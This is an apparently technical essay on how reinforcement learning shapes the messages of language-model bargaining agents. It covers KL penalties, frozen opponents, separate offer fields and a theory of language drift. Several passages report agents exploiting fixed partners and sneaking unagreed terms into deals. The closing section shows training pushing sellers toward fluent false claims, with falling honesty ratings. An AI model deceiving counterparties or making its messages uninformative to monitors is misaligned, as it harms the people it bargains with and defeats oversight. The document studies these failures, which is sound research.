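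These figures are only a rough guide, because training programs apply the penalty in different ways. Some add up the divergence over a whole dialogue, and others average it over the words. In a 200-word dialogue, a total of 10 nats averages 0.05 per word, so penalizing the average while keeping the full reward would make the penalty 200 times smaller. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. If that spread is 0.2, the rewards become five times larger, and the same β has a fifth of the weight relative to them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues converted rewards to ranks first, so their penalty has no fixed equivalent in cents. Finally, the formula for π* describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to convergence, and real runs stop short of that.

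Even so, a penalty of 0.001 looks too weak to be the main reason the haggling agents kept writing English. It would favour English between equally profitable messages, but its pull on each update is tiny compared with the reward's. There are at least three other possible reasons:

- The runs may have been too short for the wording to change much. Each lasted at most 24 hours.
- The researchers trained only a small adapter, of rank 32. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how the weights can change, although a small change in weights can still have a large effect on the text.
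- Qwen3-8B wrote fluent English from the start, and the reward may have given it no reason to stop.

A direct test would repeat the haggling runs with no KL penalty (β = 0), then with all the weights trainable, then with ten times as many updates, and measure the messages' perplexity each time. Until someone does this, the other evidence is mixed. A small model playing a version of Among Us produced random tokens when the KL penalty was too weak, but the agents in *Breaking the Impasse* wrote readable messages without one.

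Tabacof and Joglekar's results suggest that the size of each update matters. Their smallest seller leaked code and overused "I appreciate" when trained at ten times the standard learning rate. A copy trained at three times the standard rate, with the same penalty and for the same 56 steps, began only 17.5% of its messages with "I appreciate".

Divergence didn't show which sellers were writing badly. The researchers had set four checks in advance, covering deal rates, formatting errors, length and transcripts they read themselves. Their largest seller, trained at the tripled rate, passed all four with a divergence of 0.437, while the small seller with the leaked code failed three with a lower divergence of 0.313.

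One reason may be that repetition is cheap. Before training, the small seller already began 16% of its messages with "I appreciate". If nothing else changed, raising that share to 53.4%, as training at the highest rate did, would add

0.534 × ln(0.534/0.16) + 0.466 × ln(0.466/0.84) ≈ 0.37 nats

per message, at a cost of about 0.015 when β is 0.04. A KL penalty is much better at discouraging text that the reference model would almost never produce, such as random tokens, than at stopping an agent from overusing a common phrase.

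### A partner that doesn't learn

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give three reasons for training against a fixed opponent. First, the reward for a given strategy stays the same during training. Second, a fixed opponent prevents the collapse into a degenerate routine that can happen when two learning agents adapt to each other. Third, the opponent they chose, GPT-4.1, bargains well enough for the agent to learn from it.

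They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle over products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Neither side knew the other's limit, and in about 35% of the scenarios no price suited both. The models first learned by imitation, from filtered negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had played against itself. They then played against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each scenario. The reward for each attempt was

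0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus

Parsing, execution and consistency are each scored from 0 to 1. Parsing measures whether the agent's commands are well formed, and execution measures whether they run without errors. The consistency score falls if the agent accepts a worse deal than one it has already refused, or proposes terms worse than those the opponent has already rejected. A KL penalty discourages the agent from moving away from the imitation-trained model, with β set to 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger.

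The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 in scenarios where a deal was possible. The surplus shares cover completed deals only.

| Agent | Deals: untrained | After imitation | After reward training | Share: untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% | 86% | 70% | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B seller | 80% | 70% | 78% | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97% | 72% | 96% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
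| 14B seller | 97% | 49% | 99% | 39% | 58% | 40% |

Imitation made the agents drive harder bargains, and reinforcement learning undid this. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, an opponent the agents hadn't trained with. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because closing a deal can earn a share of the surplus and walking away earns none.

That explanation fits only the 14B seller, which captured 29% of the available surplus after imitation and 40% after reward training (deal rate multiplied by share). The other three agents captured less after reward training, even though part of the reward was for surplus. The 8B buyer, for example, fell from 35% to 14%. Perhaps the rewards for well-formed commands and consistency outweighed the reward for surplus, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

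It is also odd that models penalised for departing from their imitation-trained versions ended up bargaining like the untrained ones, so the penalty evidently didn't stop their bargaining from changing. Bergemann and colleagues write that the penalty preserves "language quality", but they report no measure of the messages' wording and no run with a learning opponent. Their study therefore gives a good argument for using a fixed opponent, but no evidence that doing so keeps messages readable.

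A bug found during development shows that wording can also change for reasons unrelated to the partner. When a negotiation became too long for the model to process, as about 3% did at the start of training, the program ended it with a reward of zero and put a placeholder where the model's words would have been. In an early version, the placeholder was a double quotation mark. GRPO treated the mark as something the model had written before failing, which made quotation marks less likely after long conversations. Replacing it with a padding symbol that the model never writes fixed the problem.

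A frozen partner also never learns from being exploited, so an agent can profit from its weaknesses for as long as training lasts. The frozen buyers in the haggling study kept accepting prices above their own limits, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins because of a false claim about rock-paper-scissors. The small seller with the leaked code made detectable gains only against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners.

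A frozen partner doesn't guarantee good English either. It rules out a private code that both sides learn together, but a modern language model can understand text that would annoy or confuse a person, such as that seller's code fragments. Yarats and Lewis found that with a weaker partner, even gibberish can earn high rewards.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest training the agent against several models, or against earlier versions of itself. A varied group of partners should be harder to exploit, but if they are all language models, the agent still has little reason to write messages that people find clear.

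### A separate field for the offer

In Deal or No Deal, both players have to enter the same agreement separately, which made GPT-3.5's inverted proposals possible. The later haggling and contract studies avoid this by giving each offer a fixed meaning.

In Bergemann and colleagues' game, an agent makes a binding offer with a command such as make_offer(950) and sends non-binding text with a different command. In their example about a used laptop, the buyer offers $950 and complains that the price is too high. It then offers $1,050 with no message, and the seller accepts, also with no message. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also use separate fields for the message and the price. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers write two or three sentences and then a block of structured data, which the program uses to update a shared draft of the contract. The buyer sees the sentences and the draft, but not the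 data block.

When the offer is a command separate from the message, a bid of $1.70 means $1.70 whatever the buyer writes next to it. Researchers can also reward correct formatting without a judge. Bergemann and colleagues' agents can earn up to 1.0 of a possible 2.5 points for well-formed commands that run, but nothing for well-formed English.

The separate field may protect the prose indirectly. Suppose the outcome depends only on the offer a, and not on the message m that goes with it. In the formula for π*, the factor exp(r(a)/β) is then the same for every message that could accompany that offer, so it cancels:

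π*(m | a) = π_ref(m | a)

At the optimum, the agent makes different offers but words each one as the reference model would have. This resembles the salt example, in which training raised the seller's price but barely changed its pleasantries. Real runs don't reach the optimum, but a reward that doesn't depend on the wording at least doesn't push the wording in any consistent direction.

The drawback is that if only the price affects the reward, the agent has no reason to explain the price, reveal what it wants or even make the message match the offer. This does little harm in haggling over a price, but in Deal or No Deal, an agent that writes only pleasantries could miss a division that would be better for both sides. Anyone monitoring the agent by reading its messages would also learn little about how it bargains.

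A separate field can even hide a change to the deal. During training, Tabacof and Joglekar's program let a seller attach terms to its acceptance and closed the deal on those terms, even if the buyer had never offered them. A buyer that read "I accept" could therefore have ended up with a contract it hadn't agreed to. Their final tests ignored the attached terms but recorded how often sellers tried to add them. At most 5% of the acceptances that closed a deal had terms attached for untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate, compared with 56% for the small seller trained at ten times that rate.

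### Does readable English cost reward?

Researchers could limit drift more strictly, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* argues that any limit lowers the reward a model can reach. The paper studies models that write out their reasoning and then answer a question. They earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the reasoning looks like. It defines language drift as the average, over questions, of

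KL(P_human ‖ π)

where P_human gives the probability that people would write a particular piece of reasoning and answer. The order is the reverse of the one in a KL penalty. A KL penalty mainly charges an agent for writing things the reference model wouldn't write. This definition mainly counts it as drift when a model stops writing things that people would.

The paper proves that training for correct answers alone puts no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised training does. It also proves that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. The proofs assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and a nonzero chance that people would write any given text. They also assume that, for every question, some answers are more likely to be correct than others.

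The last result has a short proof. A model earns the most by always giving the best answer, but people sometimes give other answers, so this perfect model has infinite drift. If we take the best model within some finite drift limit and draw 1% of its answers from the perfect model instead, the expected reward goes up. The original model was the best one within the limit, so the mixture must be outside it.

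An example shows how little this has to do with readability. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as people do except that it is correct with probability q. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9/q) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − q))

| Correct answers | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Every model in the table writes as clearly as a person, and the models drift from people only because they make fewer mistakes. With the KL divergence taken in the same order as in the penalty, even the perfect model is just ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats away from people, and drifting further would not increase its reward.

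The paper acknowledges that drift can come entirely from the answers, but argues that this still counts. If a model reasoned as badly as people do on a hard problem and then answered correctly, its reasoning would no longer mean what it appears to mean. That is a fair point about such a model, but another model could earn the same reward by writing sound, readable reasoning more often than people do, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper also says it doesn't establish how much drift a useful gain in reward requires.

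The experiments address a different question, whether reinforcement learning causes more drift than supervised training. The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with each method, using five random seeds, for 30 runs. Three other language models then read growing portions of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to.

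Solutions from the reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow than those from their supervised counterparts, by 0.24 and 0.17 on the paper's summary score. The reward-trained Qwen model scored 0.02 higher than its supervised counterpart. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. The researchers conclude that drift comes from learning something new.

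The printed solutions are still readable English. In one, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama model calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog" but correctly answers $70. The reading test may also have picked up differences in style. The reward-trained models often restated the facts of the problem before calculating, which would leave someone who read only the first half of a solution with less information to work from.

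None of the experiments tests whether limiting drift lowers the reward. The paper cites DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made a model's reasoning more readable but hurt its performance.

The theorem carries over to bargaining only in part. It best fits the strategy notes that some agents write before each message and that no partner reads. Messages are different because the partner's response can depend on them. A similar proof should work against a frozen partner, but the drift it requires could be harmless, such as always opening with the same well-written bid. If the partner understands only English, abandoning English lowers the reward.

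When both copies learn, the mixing step can fail. In the hat-and-book game, a pair always succeeds if both players use English or both use the swapped code. But if each player independently chooses between the two with equal probability, they succeed in only 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of games. The mixed policy does worse than either of the policies it combines, so the proof doesn't apply to joint self-play as it stands.

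The little evidence from bargaining doesn't show that keeping messages readable leads to worse deals. Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller gained 0.037 at triple the standard learning rate and passed all four checks. At ten times the standard rate, it gained 0.050 and wrote much worse prose, but the 95% interval for that gain (0.028 to 0.073) includes 0.037, so its deals may have been no better.

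### Fluent lies

A message can pass all of these safeguards and still be false. Suppose a rice seller's limit is $1.00, the reference model writes "I can't go below $1.00" twice as often as "I can't go below $1.40", and the false sentence raises the seller's share of a $1.00 surplus by 10 cents. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false sentence by e^(0.10/0.04), or about 12, so the seller uses it 86% of the time instead of 33%. At β = 0.001, the seller uses it practically every time.

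A separate price field records the offer correctly whether the seller's claims are true or false, and a frozen buyer that treats a false claim as true at the start of training will still do so at the end. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' seller-only runs, which used a KL penalty, a frozen buyer and a separate price field, the sellers' honesty ratings fell further than in joint self-play.
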